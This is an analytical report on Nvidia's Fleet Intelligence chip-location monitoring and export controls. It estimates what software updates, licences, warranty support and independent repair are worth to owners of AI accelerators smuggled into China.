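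Accounts also differ on whether Nvidia receives the data. Korea JoongAng Daily quotes a TechCrunch report saying that Fleet Intelligence "does not provide data directly to Nvidia" and cannot by itself identify smuggled stock. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says the agent sends its readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Jacobs writes that Nvidia can see when its chips turn up in places where US rules do not permit them.

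These accounts may be compatible. Nvidia's computers could store the readings in the customer's account, with Nvidia's staff looking at them only if the customer agrees. If so, Nvidia's policy, not the technology, keeps it from knowing where the chips are, and it could change that policy. The attestation check already gives Nvidia the GPU's identity and an IP address. Nvidia's announcement, as the press reported it, did not commit the company to sending BIS a continuous feed.

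If only the customer sees a chip's location, Nvidia cannot use it to decide which chips should get an update. Nvidia would first need the customer to share the location, or BIS to pass on what it learned in an audit.

The location is approximate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. An estimate accurate enough to identify the country would show that a server had moved from Malaysia to China, but not that it had moved to a different company in the same city.

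Monitoring could still help with one trick that has fooled inspectors. US prosecutors allege that an intermediary in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that around $510 million of equipment went on to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. The smugglers allegedly put replica servers in place of the real ones for inspectors to find. (These are allegations, and Exame is careful to point out that no court has found the defendants guilty.)

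A replica may look real on a rack, but it lacks the secret key of a real Blackwell chip, so it could not pass Fleet Intelligence's attestation. An auditor who knew how many chips the company had bought could compare that with the number reporting. The comparison would be weaker for H100s and H200s, which the service monitors but does not attest. It would also depend on the chips having been enrolled before they disappeared.

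Nvidia also plans to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*. That seems sensible because the agent reports which chips are running, and a visitor can ask who is using them.

### What happens to a company that refuses?

Nvidia has not said so far which services are tied to registration or monitoring. TechRadar reports that the company disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties, and TecnoAndroid adds that the company did not explain how auditors would verify location. If a neocloud refused to comply, Nvidia could withhold partner status, support, new chips or some combination of these, and the neocloud would care much more about losing some of these than others.

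Nvidia's past conduct suggests that it would restrict sales of new chips first. Huang told senators that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer under investigation for smuggling, on a no-sale list. The Korea Times reports that this happened after some of Nvidia's inspections were blocked. In July, Tom's Hardware had described a "whitelist" of companies to which Nvidia would sell, and visits by Nvidia staff to customers' data centres at the White House's urging. These measures all concern future sales. A customer on the no-sale list still has the chips it bought earlier, and Huang, as reported, did not mention cutting off updates for those chips.

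Rules that BIS issued in November 2026 require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia stopped shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries. A neocloud in one of the five countries might install Fleet Intelligence in the hope of getting a licence. A sales executive at one reseller told Martin that his company would promise to use the tool if that might help it get one. None of the BIS rules that Martin describes makes the tool a condition of a licence.

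Losing access to new chips would probably matter far more than losing support to a neocloud that plans to expand, but it would not matter to a company that already has all the chips it wants. If many foreign neoclouds enrol over the next year, that will therefore be good evidence that they want to keep buying from Nvidia, but poor evidence that drivers and engineers' help would have been enough to persuade them.

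Enforcement also depends on whether Nvidia is willing to lose a customer, which is why Petrie wanted regulators rather than vendors to decide who gets a licence. Nvidia has created new posts, including chief compliance officer, and given its board a committee on national security and export controls. It first said that the compliance officer would report to a committee of the board, but a week later said that the officer would report to Huang as well as the board. John Busenbark, who teaches management at the University of Notre Dame, told Reuters that the role was "almost certainly more ceremonial than substantive", according to Korea JoongAng Daily.

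Congress also seems skeptical. Huang's prepared testimony presented Fleet Intelligence as one of Nvidia's measures against diversion, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling* (Tom's Guide). Representative Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had questioned Huang and Teter in private earlier that week. Mast concluded that Nvidia probably had the controls of a company that made chips for video games, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (KIOS, 2026).

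### Bills in Congress

The main proposal to make location checks compulsory for all exporters is the Chip Security Act. As introduced in May 2025, the bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced chips have a way to verify their location before they are exported. Companies with export licences would also have to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip had been diverted or tampered with.

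That version applies to chips at the point of export. It does not require vendors to withhold drivers, patches or repairs from chips whose location can't be verified, and it does little about chips already smuggled. It could make it easier to tie those services to location checks later, because every newly exported chip would come with a way to check its location.

The Act had not become law when Huang testified in December 2026, though The Korea Times reports that both it and the AI Overwatch Act, another bill to control chip exports, had support from both parties. Members of the Senate Banking Committee had asked in June for a markup of bipartisan legislation to keep advanced chips out of China, according to the committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026). In a markup, a committee amends a bill and votes on it.

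Nvidia has strongly opposed proposals to put trackers in its hardware. It told readers of Tom's Hardware that it does not install secret tracking devices, much the same as it had told Washington. Fleet Intelligence lets the company ask for location data without abandoning this position, because customers install the agent themselves and can read its code. The drawback is that customers can also remove it.

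Congress has made more progress on remote access, or renting chips over the internet. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to stop Chinese companies from using American AI hardware in other countries, but the bill stalled in the Senate. Nvidia has since asked Congress to give BIS clear legal authority for its own rules on remote access. Those rules may matter a lot to neoclouds, but they govern who may use a chip, not who may repair or update it.

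In May 2025, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, announced plans for a more drastic bill. It would direct regulators to require tracking of exported chips and to prevent chips without a proper licence from starting up. The second measure resembles Petrie's offline licensing and would require a way to stop chips from working, which Nvidia says its chips should never have.

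## How much are software, licences and updates worth compared with the hardware?

Nvidia's main software subscription has a list price of $4,500 per GPU per year. Free updates can be worth more than that on a new chip, because they have raised the output of some Blackwell systems by 50% or more within a few months. Nvidia can refuse to support a particular chip, but it would struggle to stop that chip's owner from getting the free updates.

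### What does Nvidia charge?

Owners activate Nvidia's AI Enterprise subscription by registering serial numbers. Nvidia's *Pricing* lists it at $4,500 per GPU for one year, $13,500 for three years and $18,000 for five. A perpetual licence with five years of support costs $22,500. Cloud customers can instead pay $1 per GPU per hour, or $8,760 for a GPU that runs all year, but this option includes only three support calls. Universities and start-ups in Nvidia's discount programmes pay a quarter of the list price for a subscription.

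Resellers set their own prices. pi3g's *NVIDIA AI Enterprise Subscription Cost in 2026* lists €5,800 for one year and €17,000 for three, before tax, although this product also includes Omniverse, Nvidia's software for 3D simulation.

These prices are only a rough guide to what owners would give up by not registering. A company that pays $4,500 for the subscription presumably thinks it is worth at least that much. But some cards, such as the H100 NVL, come with a five-year subscription, so their owners don't have to decide whether to pay for it. Nvidia also includes the subscription with its own Hopper DGX servers, but owners of Blackwell DGX servers have to buy it separately.

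The included subscription also loses value with time. The five years start 90 days after Nvidia ships the board to the server maker, and Nvidia doesn't let anyone change the start date. If Nvidia shipped an H100 NVL in January 2024, its subscription will run out in about April 2029. An owner who first registers it in December 2026 will get 28 of the 60 months, which are worth $8,400 at the five-year list price, compared with $18,000 for the full term. Registration therefore offers less to owners of older chips, who are also more likely to have bought them second-hand.

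Many of the chips in large clusters are SXM versions, which don't come with the subscription. Server makers mount them on a shared board, usually eight at a time. Nvidia's *GPU Expert Support Covered Products* (2025) offers troubleshooting for the H100, H200, B200 and B300 SXM and for the GB200 and GB300, but excludes PCIe cards. This contract requires registration before Nvidia owes the customer any support.

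As far as one can tell from Nvidia's accounts, all this software brings in little money compared with the hardware. Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* reports data-centre revenue of $193.7 billion for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, with $162.4 billion from computing and $31.4 billion from networking. The breakdown doesn't list software separately, but a million one-year subscriptions at full list price would bring in only $4.5 billion, less than 3% of the computing revenue.

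Software revenue understates what the software is worth, because Nvidia gives away the driver and CUDA and recovers their cost in the price of its hardware. Nobody would buy the chips without that software. How much more work a chip does after updates is a better measure of what an owner would lose if the updates stopped.

### Gains on unchanged hardware

Two benchmarks allow this comparison. MLPerf is a suite of tests that companies run on their own systems, submitting the results to MLCommons, an industry consortium. InferenceX, formerly InferenceMAX, comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which reruns its tests as new software appears. The results below are all for inference, which means running a finished model, and count the tokens (words or pieces of words) that a system handles per second.

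Nvidia compared two rounds of MLPerf, six months apart, on its GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips. In the "server" test, requests arrive over time and need prompt answers, while in the "offline" test the system has all the requests from the start. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) uses InferenceX to follow several chips running the model DeepSeek-R1. A later article, *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026), does the same for DeepSeek-V4 Pro from its release in late April 2026. PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek-V4 on GB300 with SGLang*, which credits contributors from Nvidia, also draws on InferenceX results.

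| Chip | Model and test | Period | Output multiplied by | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | DeepSeek-R1, server | Six months to April 2026 | 2.77 | Nvidia (vendor) |
| GB300 | DeepSeek-R1, offline | Six months to April 2026 | 1.68 | Nvidia (vendor) |
| GB300 | Llama 3.1 405B, server | Six months to April 2026 | 1.52 | Nvidia (vendor) |
| GB300 | Llama 3.1 405B, offline | Six months to April 2026 | 1.21 | Nvidia (vendor) |
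| GB300 | DeepSeek-V4 Pro, 40 tokens a second per user | April to June 2026 | 2.1 | PyTorch, from InferenceX |
| B200 | DeepSeek-V4 Pro, 50 tokens a second per user | Late April to 5 June 2026 | About 1.7 | Shan and colleagues |
| B200 | DeepSeek-R1, best cases | October 2025 to February 2026 | 2 | Patel and colleagues |
| H200 | DeepSeek-R1, one server | October 2025 to February 2026 | 1 (no change) | Patel and colleagues |

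The H200's performance had not improved in four months because, according to Patel and colleagues, its software had been close to the chip's theoretical limit on this workload from the start. They did find steady gains on Hopper chips with another model, GPT-OSS 120B, so even a mature chip can benefit from updates. But an owner cut off from updates would probably lose much less on a smuggled H200 than on a smuggled B200.

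Companies also report much larger gains, most of which depend on a weak starting point. PyTorch's headline fivefold gain for the GB300 compares a June system that used multi-token prediction, which generates several tokens at a time, with an April system that did not. When both systems used it, the gain was 2.6-fold at 80 tokens a second per user. SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* reports that AMD's MI355X improved by a factor of 110 in 26 days. The gain was that large because the MI355X had started at a barely usable 20 tokens a second per chip.

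Nvidia has also claimed up to a fivefold improvement in four months for low-latency work on the GB200. For the MLPerf round of September 2026, Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* claims that software raised performance to as much as 1.6 times that of the previous round, but doesn't name the chip or workload. Both figures are best cases, so they are not much use for estimating what an ordinary owner would lose.

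A 1.5-fold performance gain from software in a year seems a reasonable assumption for a fairly new chip, though some workloads gain far more. Each new model also needs more programming work. DeepSeek-V4 Pro needed new routines for its unusual internal design, then ran faster as programmers improved those routines and found better ways to divide the work among chips and manage their memory. An owner who froze all software in March 2026 might still run DeepSeek-R1 as fast as before, but would have no ready-made way to run V4 Pro.

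These gains came largely from software that anyone can download. The two main engines in the InferenceX results, vLLM and SGLang, are open-source programs for running models. PyTorch traces the improvements in SGLang to numbered changes in SGLang's public code. Nvidia's engineers contributed to this work, and anyone can use their contributions. Nvidia's MLPerf gains relied on TensorRT-LLM and Dynamo, which are also open source, and its entry for one new image-and-text model used vLLM. DataCenterNews Asia Pacific reports that Nvidia linked much of the improvement to the open-source software built around CUDA.

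TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's own engine, had a worse start with DeepSeek-V4 Pro than the community's engines. One of its routines could handle only models with an internal width of 4,096, and V4 Pro has a width of 7,168, so a check in the code stopped the engine with an error message. Nvidia's engineers removed the check without extending the routine, and for more than a week the engine could produce corrupted answers without crashing. Shan and colleagues found the problem and wrote the repair without special access, because the code was public.

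Independent programmers can also produce gains. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) describes TileRT, an engine from an open-source community, which served one user at 340 tokens a second on eight B200 chips, three times the best result from a conventional engine at the same numerical precision. However, TileRT serves only one request at a time and handles fewer tokens per chip overall than a busy GB300 system. Xiaomi and Z.ai, both Chinese companies, already use it for their fast services. It still needs particular driver versions, so owners can't get these gains without a suitable driver.

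### How long can an owner stand still?

If Nvidia found a way to withhold new drivers from the owner of one chip, but he could still download everything else, he would still get most of the gains above, because they came from programs that run on top of the driver. He would have a problem only when those programs began to require a newer driver.

That tends to happen when Nvidia moves to a new major version of CUDA. Nvidia's *Minor Version Compatibility* lists driver 450 as the minimum for CUDA 11, 525 for CUDA 12 and 580 for CUDA 13. Nvidia issued its release notes for CUDA 13.0 in August 2025 and has since documented versions up to 13.5. An owner who froze the driver at 580 in 2025 can therefore run programs built with any of these versions, as long as the programs contain machine code for the owner's chip and don't rely on PTX.

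The makers of AI software also keep supporting older versions of CUDA for a while. PyTorch is a good test because so many models depend on it. Its 2026 release, version 2.12, uses CUDA 13.0 as standard but keeps a legacy build for CUDA 12.6, according to PyTorch's *Introducing CUDA 13.2 and Deprecating CUDA 12.8 (Release 2.12)*. In the previous release, the 12.6 build included machine code for Hopper, according to PyTorch's *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11*. So an H100 with a driver from the 525 branch, which came out in late 2022, could probably run a 2026 version of PyTorch.

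Blackwell owners would have less time. The CUDA 12.6 build of PyTorch 2.11 has no code for Blackwell, and PyTorch dropped the 12.8 build, which supports it, in version 2.12. Blackwell owners with a driver older than 580 would have to stay on version 2.11, compile PyTorch themselves or install Nvidia's compatibility package for old drivers. Nvidia says they can extract this package from the ordinary driver installer, but if they could get the installer, they could usually install the new driver instead.

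So a frozen driver might remain useful for three years or more on a Hopper chip, but for much less time on an early Blackwell chip. These estimates are for PyTorch. A program that needs the latest CUDA features will stop working sooner.

Owners of older Nvidia chips are already losing software support. CUDA 13 can no longer build programs for three older generations, Maxwell, Pascal and Volta. Volta includes the V100, launched in 2017, which many laboratories used to train models. Nvidia's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support* says that existing programs for these chips will keep running, and that driver 580, the last branch to support them, will be supported until mid-2028. By then, the V100 will have had about 11 years of driver support.

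Other software has dropped Volta sooner. When Nvidia removed Volta support from new versions of cuDNN, its library of neural-network routines, PyTorch dropped Volta from its CUDA 12.8 build so that other users could have the newer library. Owners of the V100, a Volta chip, could still use the CUDA 12.6 build. They have therefore fallen further behind current software over several years. Registration wouldn't have prevented this, because Nvidia withdrew support from the whole generation.

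A driver that no longer gets updates causes security problems before it stops running new models. In May 2026, Nvidia fixed 14 flaws in its drivers and related software, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. The worst, CVE-2026-24187, affects the Linux driver and has a severity of 8.8 out of 10. GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA reveal more GPU driver security flaws for May 2026* (2026) describes it as a use-after-free error, in which a program keeps using memory that the driver has already released. An attacker might use it to steal data, run code or gain more control of the system.

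The attacker must first be able to run something on the machine, so the risk is much greater for a neocloud, which rents its machines to strangers, than for a company whose only users are its own employees. The UAE Cyber Security Council also warned of a flaw in Nvidia's manager for virtual GPUs that could let an attacker run code, another concern for businesses that share chips among customers. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing power for American researchers, told its members that the Linux driver flaws looked most relevant to them.

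In the forum thread *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, an operator asked Nvidia whether patching was mandatory when an attacker would need local access. The operator said that its GPUs were in Dell servers on a financial customer's isolated network, that it had no Enterprise support licence, and that Dell had referred it to Nvidia. It might well have decided to put off patching, as the owner of a smuggled chip on a private network might.

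Neither of them would need a licence to get the patch, because Nvidia puts these fixes in its ordinary driver releases. TweakTown's *NVIDIA issues Security Bulletin for GeForce users* reports that Nvidia even released them for the generations that CUDA 13 dropped. A neocloud therefore has no reason to pay for the patch at present, but it would probably pay a good deal to avoid the security hole that withholding the patch would leave open on an unregistered chip.

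### What would 100 chips lose?

A worked example shows how much depends on whether the owner can get a copy. Chip prices vary from deal to deal, so the example assumes a round $40,000 per Blackwell chip, including its share of the server. A company in Singapore and the customer in Shenzhen each have 100 of these chips, worth $4 million, and at first each gets 100 units of work a day from them.

Over the next year, updates raise output by a factor of 1.5. The company in Singapore installs them all and ends the year at 150 units a day. If the customer in Shenzhen gets none, he is still at 100 units and needs 50 more chips to keep up. Those chips would cost him $2 million, or $20,000 for each chip he started with. He would also have to house and power them. The AI Enterprise subscription costs $4,500 per chip for the year, about 11% of the assumed price of a chip.

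The $20,000 is the gap at the end of the year. If the gains came evenly over the year, the company in Singapore would average 125 units a day, so the customer in Shenzhen would be short by the output of 25 chips on average.

An owner of unregistered chips is unlikely to go a year without updates if the files are public or a friend can forward them. If updates multiply output by *g* in a year and he installs each one *t* months late, he needs *g*^(*t*/12) times as many chips for the same output as someone who installs them at once. The table shows the effect of the delay for *g* = 1.5.

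| Delay in getting each update | Extra chips needed per 100 | Cost per original chip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $0 |
| One month | 3.4 | About $1,400 |
| Three months | 10.7 | About $4,300 |
| A full year | 50 | $20,000 |

A download page that required a login might delay him by a few days while he found a copy elsewhere. He would lose a few hundred dollars per $40,000 chip, which is probably less than a smuggler would charge for the risk of delivering it. On an H200, where *g* might be close to 1, he would lose almost nothing even with a long delay.

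Withholding updates completely could be a serious penalty, though. In the earlier invented example, the smuggler's customer paid 60 for a chip that would be worth 100 with full support, so he would buy unless the missing services were worth more than 40. If updates multiply output by 1.5 and he gets none, he ends the year with two-thirds of the output he could have had. The chip is then worth about 67 to him, so he still buys. If the factor is 2.77, as in Nvidia's best MLPerf result, he ends up with only 36% of the possible output, and the chip is worth less to him than the price. Vendors would therefore have a strong deterrent for new chips if they could reliably keep updates from smuggled ones.

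### Does CUDA give Nvidia power over a single chip?

Most AI software for Nvidia chips depends on CUDA, so an owner without it can do little AI work with the hardware. But Nvidia's control of CUDA does not by itself show that the company can already make any owner register.

The first part of this argument is right. vLLM and SGLang could run DeepSeek-V4 Pro on Nvidia chips the day it came out. Code for spreading the model across many GB200 chips was also ready almost at once, which Shan and colleagues call an example of "the CUDA moat". On AMD's MI355X, each user got only one or two tokens a second, slower than most people read. AMD's engineers fixed much of this within a month, but a buyer who wants new models to work immediately has a good reason to choose Nvidia.

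This gives Nvidia power over people deciding what to buy. It can charge more for its chips and make demands of neoclouds that want the next generation. But once a chip is in Shenzhen, Nvidia has to stop the chip's owner from getting CUDA while millions of other people continue to use it.

The driver would be hard to restrict in this way because so many customers use the same file. A single driver on Nvidia's download page supports the H100 and H200 NVL, the H20 made for China, the older A100 and workstation cards as small as the RTX A2000. To keep it from one unregistered H100, Nvidia would have to require all those customers to log in and rely on none of them sharing it. Anyone who installs PyTorch also gets copies of Nvidia's libraries, so Nvidia would have to restrict those too.

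Making CUDA harder to get could also weaken the advantage Nvidia wants to use. The independent programmers who make new models run quickly on its chips can start work on release day partly because they can download CUDA without asking permission. Some would doubtless register, but a few might spend more time on AMD's software.

Nvidia can withdraw support from an entire model or generation, as it did with Volta. It could leave the H20 out of future drivers, which would affect every H20 owner. This would be no use against smuggled H100s or B200s, because lawful owners in other countries have the same models and would lose support too.

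For chips already sold, Nvidia can readily deny one owner its engineers' help and, if server makers cooperate, replacement boards. Judging by the price of AI Enterprise, the engineers' help may be worth up to a few thousand dollars per chip per year, and probably less, since that price also covers software that people can copy. CUDA is worth much more, but it would give Nvidia leverage over a single chip only if the chip would not run with a copied driver or without a fresh licence. Nvidia would need to build that lock into the firmware or hardware, and owners would have strong reasons to break it.

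## Can independent repairers replace the vendor's warranty and support?

Chinese repair shops already fix smuggled H100s for a few per cent of the chips' price, so losing Nvidia's warranty probably matters little to the owner of an ordinary eight-GPU server. It could matter much more to the owner of a Blackwell rack, where faults in the links between 72 chips are hard to diagnose.

What Nvidia's replacement boards and engineers' time are worth depends on how often chips break, and on what somebody else charges to mend them.

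### How often do accelerators fail?

The best-known failure figures come from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 405B model on about 16,000 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributes 58.7% of them to GPU problems. The GPUs in such a job must stay synchronized, so one faulty chip can stop all the others. Meta's software handled all but three of the interruptions without significant help from staff.

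Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* converts these figures into an annual failure rate of about 9%. It does so by treating every interruption that came from a GPU or its memory as a failed chip. There were 220 of these by its count, among 16,384 chips, which does come to 9% a year. (The article's numbers don't quite fit together. It gives 148 GPU faults as 30.1% of the 419 interruptions, but 30.1% would be 126, and the annual rate would then be about 8%.)

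An interruption doesn't always mean that a chip has permanently failed, though. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of errors on Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer with 1,168 Nvidia GPUs. The most vulnerable part was the GSP, the small processor that manages the GPU. A GSP error nearly always crashed the user's job, but the remedy was to restart the server, which doesn't require Nvidia's permission. The GPUs can also swap a faulty row of memory for a spare one, and Delta's staff replaced a GPU only if this repeatedly failed.

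Meta has since published figures for a larger job, on about 32,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, about 32% of them caused by faults in the GPU or its memory. If each server held eight GPUs, as is usual for this type of machine, those faults caused about 3 interruptions a year for every 100 GPUs. However, the same paper estimates that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes. If GPU and memory faults caused the same share of those failures, they would cause about 9 a year for every 100 GPUs. The 9% figure is therefore not out of date, but it is still a rate of interruptions.

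Counts of hardware that had to be repaired or replaced are rarer. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM as seeing monthly hardware failure rates of 2–5% in its AI clusters, with many failures needing vendor repair. That figure seems to cover all the hardware, not just GPUs.

Chips can keep working long after a normal warranty ends. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo et al., 2026) describes a cluster of 128 V100s, built entirely from second-hand parts, that ran language models for a year. But the team had first stress-tested the chips and discarded the weak ones, and the V100 is simpler than the H100.

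Operators disagree about how long the chips last. An unnamed Google architect cited in the Tom's Hardware article estimated one to three years under heavy use. The blogger Goedecke notes that the head of Amazon's cloud business claimed in February 2026 that the business had never retired an A100 server, although Nvidia began making the A100 in 2020. He also mentions an anonymous commenter whose university cluster had lost under 20% of its GPUs in six years, or roughly 3% a year.

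In a well-run cluster, 9% looks like a high estimate of the share of chips that need repair each year, since a restart resolves many interruptions. The true figure may be nearer 3%, though the evidence for that is thin. Smuggled chips could fail more often, because they have often been handled roughly in transit and their owners run them hard.

### What is the warranty worth?

Nvidia paid $894 million in warranty claims in 2025, up from $81 million in 2024, according to figures from the trade publication Warranty Week cited in BGR's *Nvidia's Newest GPUs Are Costing 1,000% More In Warranty Claims*. The 2025 claims came to about 0.4% of the $215.9 billion in revenue that Nvidia (2026) reported for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026.

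Replacing a board would cost a customer much more than it costs Nvidia. Nvidia's gross margin that year was 71.1%, so each dollar of sales cost it about 29 cents. If the $894 million reflects the cost of making replacements, customers would have paid about $3.1 billion for the same goods, or 1.4% of the year's sales. As a share of all the chips then under warranty, the figure would be lower, since some claims were for chips sold in earlier years. But server makers may pay for some repairs that never appear in Nvidia's accounts.

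This rough estimate suggests that the warranty is worth around 1% of a chip's price per year. That figure may be rising, since claims grew elevenfold in a year when revenue grew by 65%. OpenCapital's *Current Liabilities*, which compiles company accounts, shows that Nvidia had set aside $2.95 billion by April 2026 for warranty costs it expected to pay fairly soon.

An average also hides the risk of a bad batch, which is much of what a warranty protects the buyer against. The American supercomputer Titan, for example, had 18,688 Nvidia GPUs, which lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, according to a 2020 study. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of AI, uses that study to estimate how fast chips wear out. *The Economics of Spatial Coordination in Critical Infrastructure Investment* (2025) describes large-scale warranty replacements on Titan before late 2015, after a system-wide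 hardware defect. The replacements fitted in 2017 often lasted more than three years.

Someone who bought a bad batch of smuggled chips would have to pay for all the replacements, unless the smuggler offered a guarantee. No repair shop can spread that risk across millions of chips, as Nvidia does.

### Repair shops in Shenzhen

*In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, a July 2025 Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, describes Chinese companies that repair chips Nvidia may not sell in China. Its main sources, two unnamed firms in Shenzhen, said about a dozen small companies now offered such repairs, mostly for H100s and A100s.

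One of the firms had repaired gaming cards for 15 years and moved into AI chips in late 2024. It did so well that its owners set up a separate company, which was repairing up to 500 AI chips a month. It charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per chip, depending on the fault. Its advertisements showed a room with space for 256 servers, where staff could test repaired chips in conditions like those in the customer's data centre. The other firm had switched from renting out GPUs to repairing them, could handle up to 200 a month, and charged about 10% of the chip's original selling price.

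Thubron's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans* reports that an H100 then sold for $45,000 to $53,000 on the black market and an A100 for $20,000 to $30,000. The first firm's charges were therefore about 3–6% of the price of an H100 and 5–14% of that of an A100. At those prices, nearly any owner would rather repair a chip than replace it.

The two firms together could handle 8,400 chips a year at full capacity. TechRadar's *Potentially tens of thousands of faulty Nvidia AI chips* gets its much larger number by assuming that the other ten or so firms are as busy as the biggest one, which nobody has shown. The firms also reported these volumes themselves, and firms that advertise on social media have a reason to exaggerate.

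The shops test software, replace fans and broken parts, and diagnose and repair faults in circuit boards and GPU memory. The memory work is the most impressive. An H100's memory is stacks of chips mounted beside the processor, and memory faults stopped Meta's later training job more often than any other problem.

*Datacenter GPU Repair*, a Japanese repairer's web page, advertises the replacement of individual memory stacks on H100s and H200s, along with repairs to power circuits, cracked solder joints and bent connectors. The page is only an advertisement, but it does state that the company turns away boards with cracked substrates or severe corrosion. No source reports what share of broken chips is beyond repair.

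Dead chips are a source of parts. A shop that receives one H100 with a cracked processor and another with failed memory might be able to make one working chip from the two. The supply of parts therefore grows with the number of smuggled chips, and Nvidia cannot control it.

Nvidia told Reuters that only it and its authorised partners could provide the service customers need. It called the use of restricted products without approved hardware, software and support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". The repair shops' orders are fairly strong evidence against the economic part of this claim, since customers were paying thousands of dollars to have such chips repaired.

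### Are Blackwell racks harder to repair?

The Reuters report described individual chips from the Hopper and Ampere generations. Since then, whole Blackwell racks have reached China. *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a November 2026 Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, describes a GB300 NVL72 in a Shanghai data centre. These racks are about two metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms.

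Bloomberg identified the rack by entering its serial number in a public warranty database, which listed Gigabyte as the manufacturer. An owner would have to give Gigabyte the same number to request a repair, so an owner who doesn't want the rack traced has a good reason not to request one.

A Chinese bank had nevertheless accepted the hardware as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan. The bank evidently did not think the lack of a warranty made the hardware worthless, but it is unclear from the report how much the bank knew about repairs.

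Liquid cooling makes the work more awkward, but repairers have dealt with it before. Lenovo's *ThinkSystem SR780a V3 GPU 水迴路維修手冊* is a public manual for servicing the water loop on a server with H100s or H200s. The job takes two people, a lift with a 181-kilogram capacity, ordinary screwdrivers, and Lenovo's kits of thermal pads and other materials that conduct heat from the chips to the cold plates. A competent repair shop could do this work if it could buy the kits or find substitutes.

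The links between the chips are probably a bigger obstacle. In an NVL72, a copper backplane called NVLink connects all 72 GPUs so they can work almost as one. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, August 2025) reported that the backplane was still not very reliable, even after long testing before use. Operators also complained that the tools for diagnosing faults were inadequate. These operators were authorised customers with access to Nvidia's engineers. The customer in Shenzhen would have had the same faults and poor tools, but no help from Nvidia.

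Patel and Nishball were describing a new product and expected the problems to ease as Nvidia and its partners worked on them. If better diagnostic tools are released as ordinary downloads, operators of smuggled racks will be able to use them too. If Nvidia gives them only to customers with support contracts, its engineers' knowledge of the backplane will be one of the more valuable things it can withhold.

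Independent repairers don't seem to be ready for Blackwell. The Japanese company refuses B200s because they are still under Nvidia's warranty, which suggests that it sees no market for the work yet, though it may be able to do it. In China, where no B200 has a valid warranty, the market already exists. Repairers may well catch up within a few years, as they did with the H100. Reuters found the shops busy about three years after that chip came out.

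### What would an owner pay without a warranty?

Suppose a fraction *f* of an owner's chips fail each year, a repair costs a fraction *r* of a chip's price, and a share *u* of the failed chips cannot be repaired and must be replaced. The owner's annual repair and replacement cost, as a fraction of the fleet's purchase price, is *f* × [(1 − *u*) × *r* + *u*].

If 9% of chips fail each year and a shop can repair every failed chip for 10% of its price, repairs cost 0.9% of the chips' total price a year. If a third of the failed chips can't be repaired, the annual cost rises to 3.6%, mostly for replacements. The table shows the annual cost at other failure rates, with repairs still at 10% of the price. The 30% row roughly matches what happened on Titan.

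| Chips failing per year | All repairable | One-third beyond repair | None repairable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1% |
| 3% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 3% |
| 9% | 0.9% | 3.6% | 9% |
| 30% | 3% | 12% | 30% |

For the customer in Shenzhen with 100 Blackwell chips at an assumed $40,000 each, 3.6% of the purchase price is $144,000 a year, or $1,440 per chip. The company in Singapore pays nothing for the same failures during its warranty, which normally lasts three years, according to Reuters' sources. After that it also pays for repairs, unless it has bought an extension. The warranty therefore saves it about 11% of the purchase price over the three years.

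Replacement prices can rise even as hardware ages. A100 servers had tripled in price to as much as $82,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, although the model was at least five years old. The very oldest chips have instead fallen in price. Cao and colleagues found V100s selling for about $60, down from $10,000 at launch, which is cheap enough for an owner to keep a box of spares.

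The formula also leaves out downtime, which may cost more than the repairs. Suppose an independent repair takes six weeks and a warranty replacement takes one. With nine failures a year among 100 chips, an owner without a warranty loses an extra 45 chip-weeks, or 0.9% of annual output. If each failure shuts down a whole eight-GPU server, the extra loss is 360 chip-weeks, or 6.9%.

He can avoid most of this loss by keeping one spare server, since on average about one would be away for repair. The spare would add a one-time 8% to the cost of his fleet. Lawful operators keep spares too. Cao and colleagues allowed for 10% extra GPUs, and Cui and colleagues calculated that large systems would need 5–20% more to cover failures.

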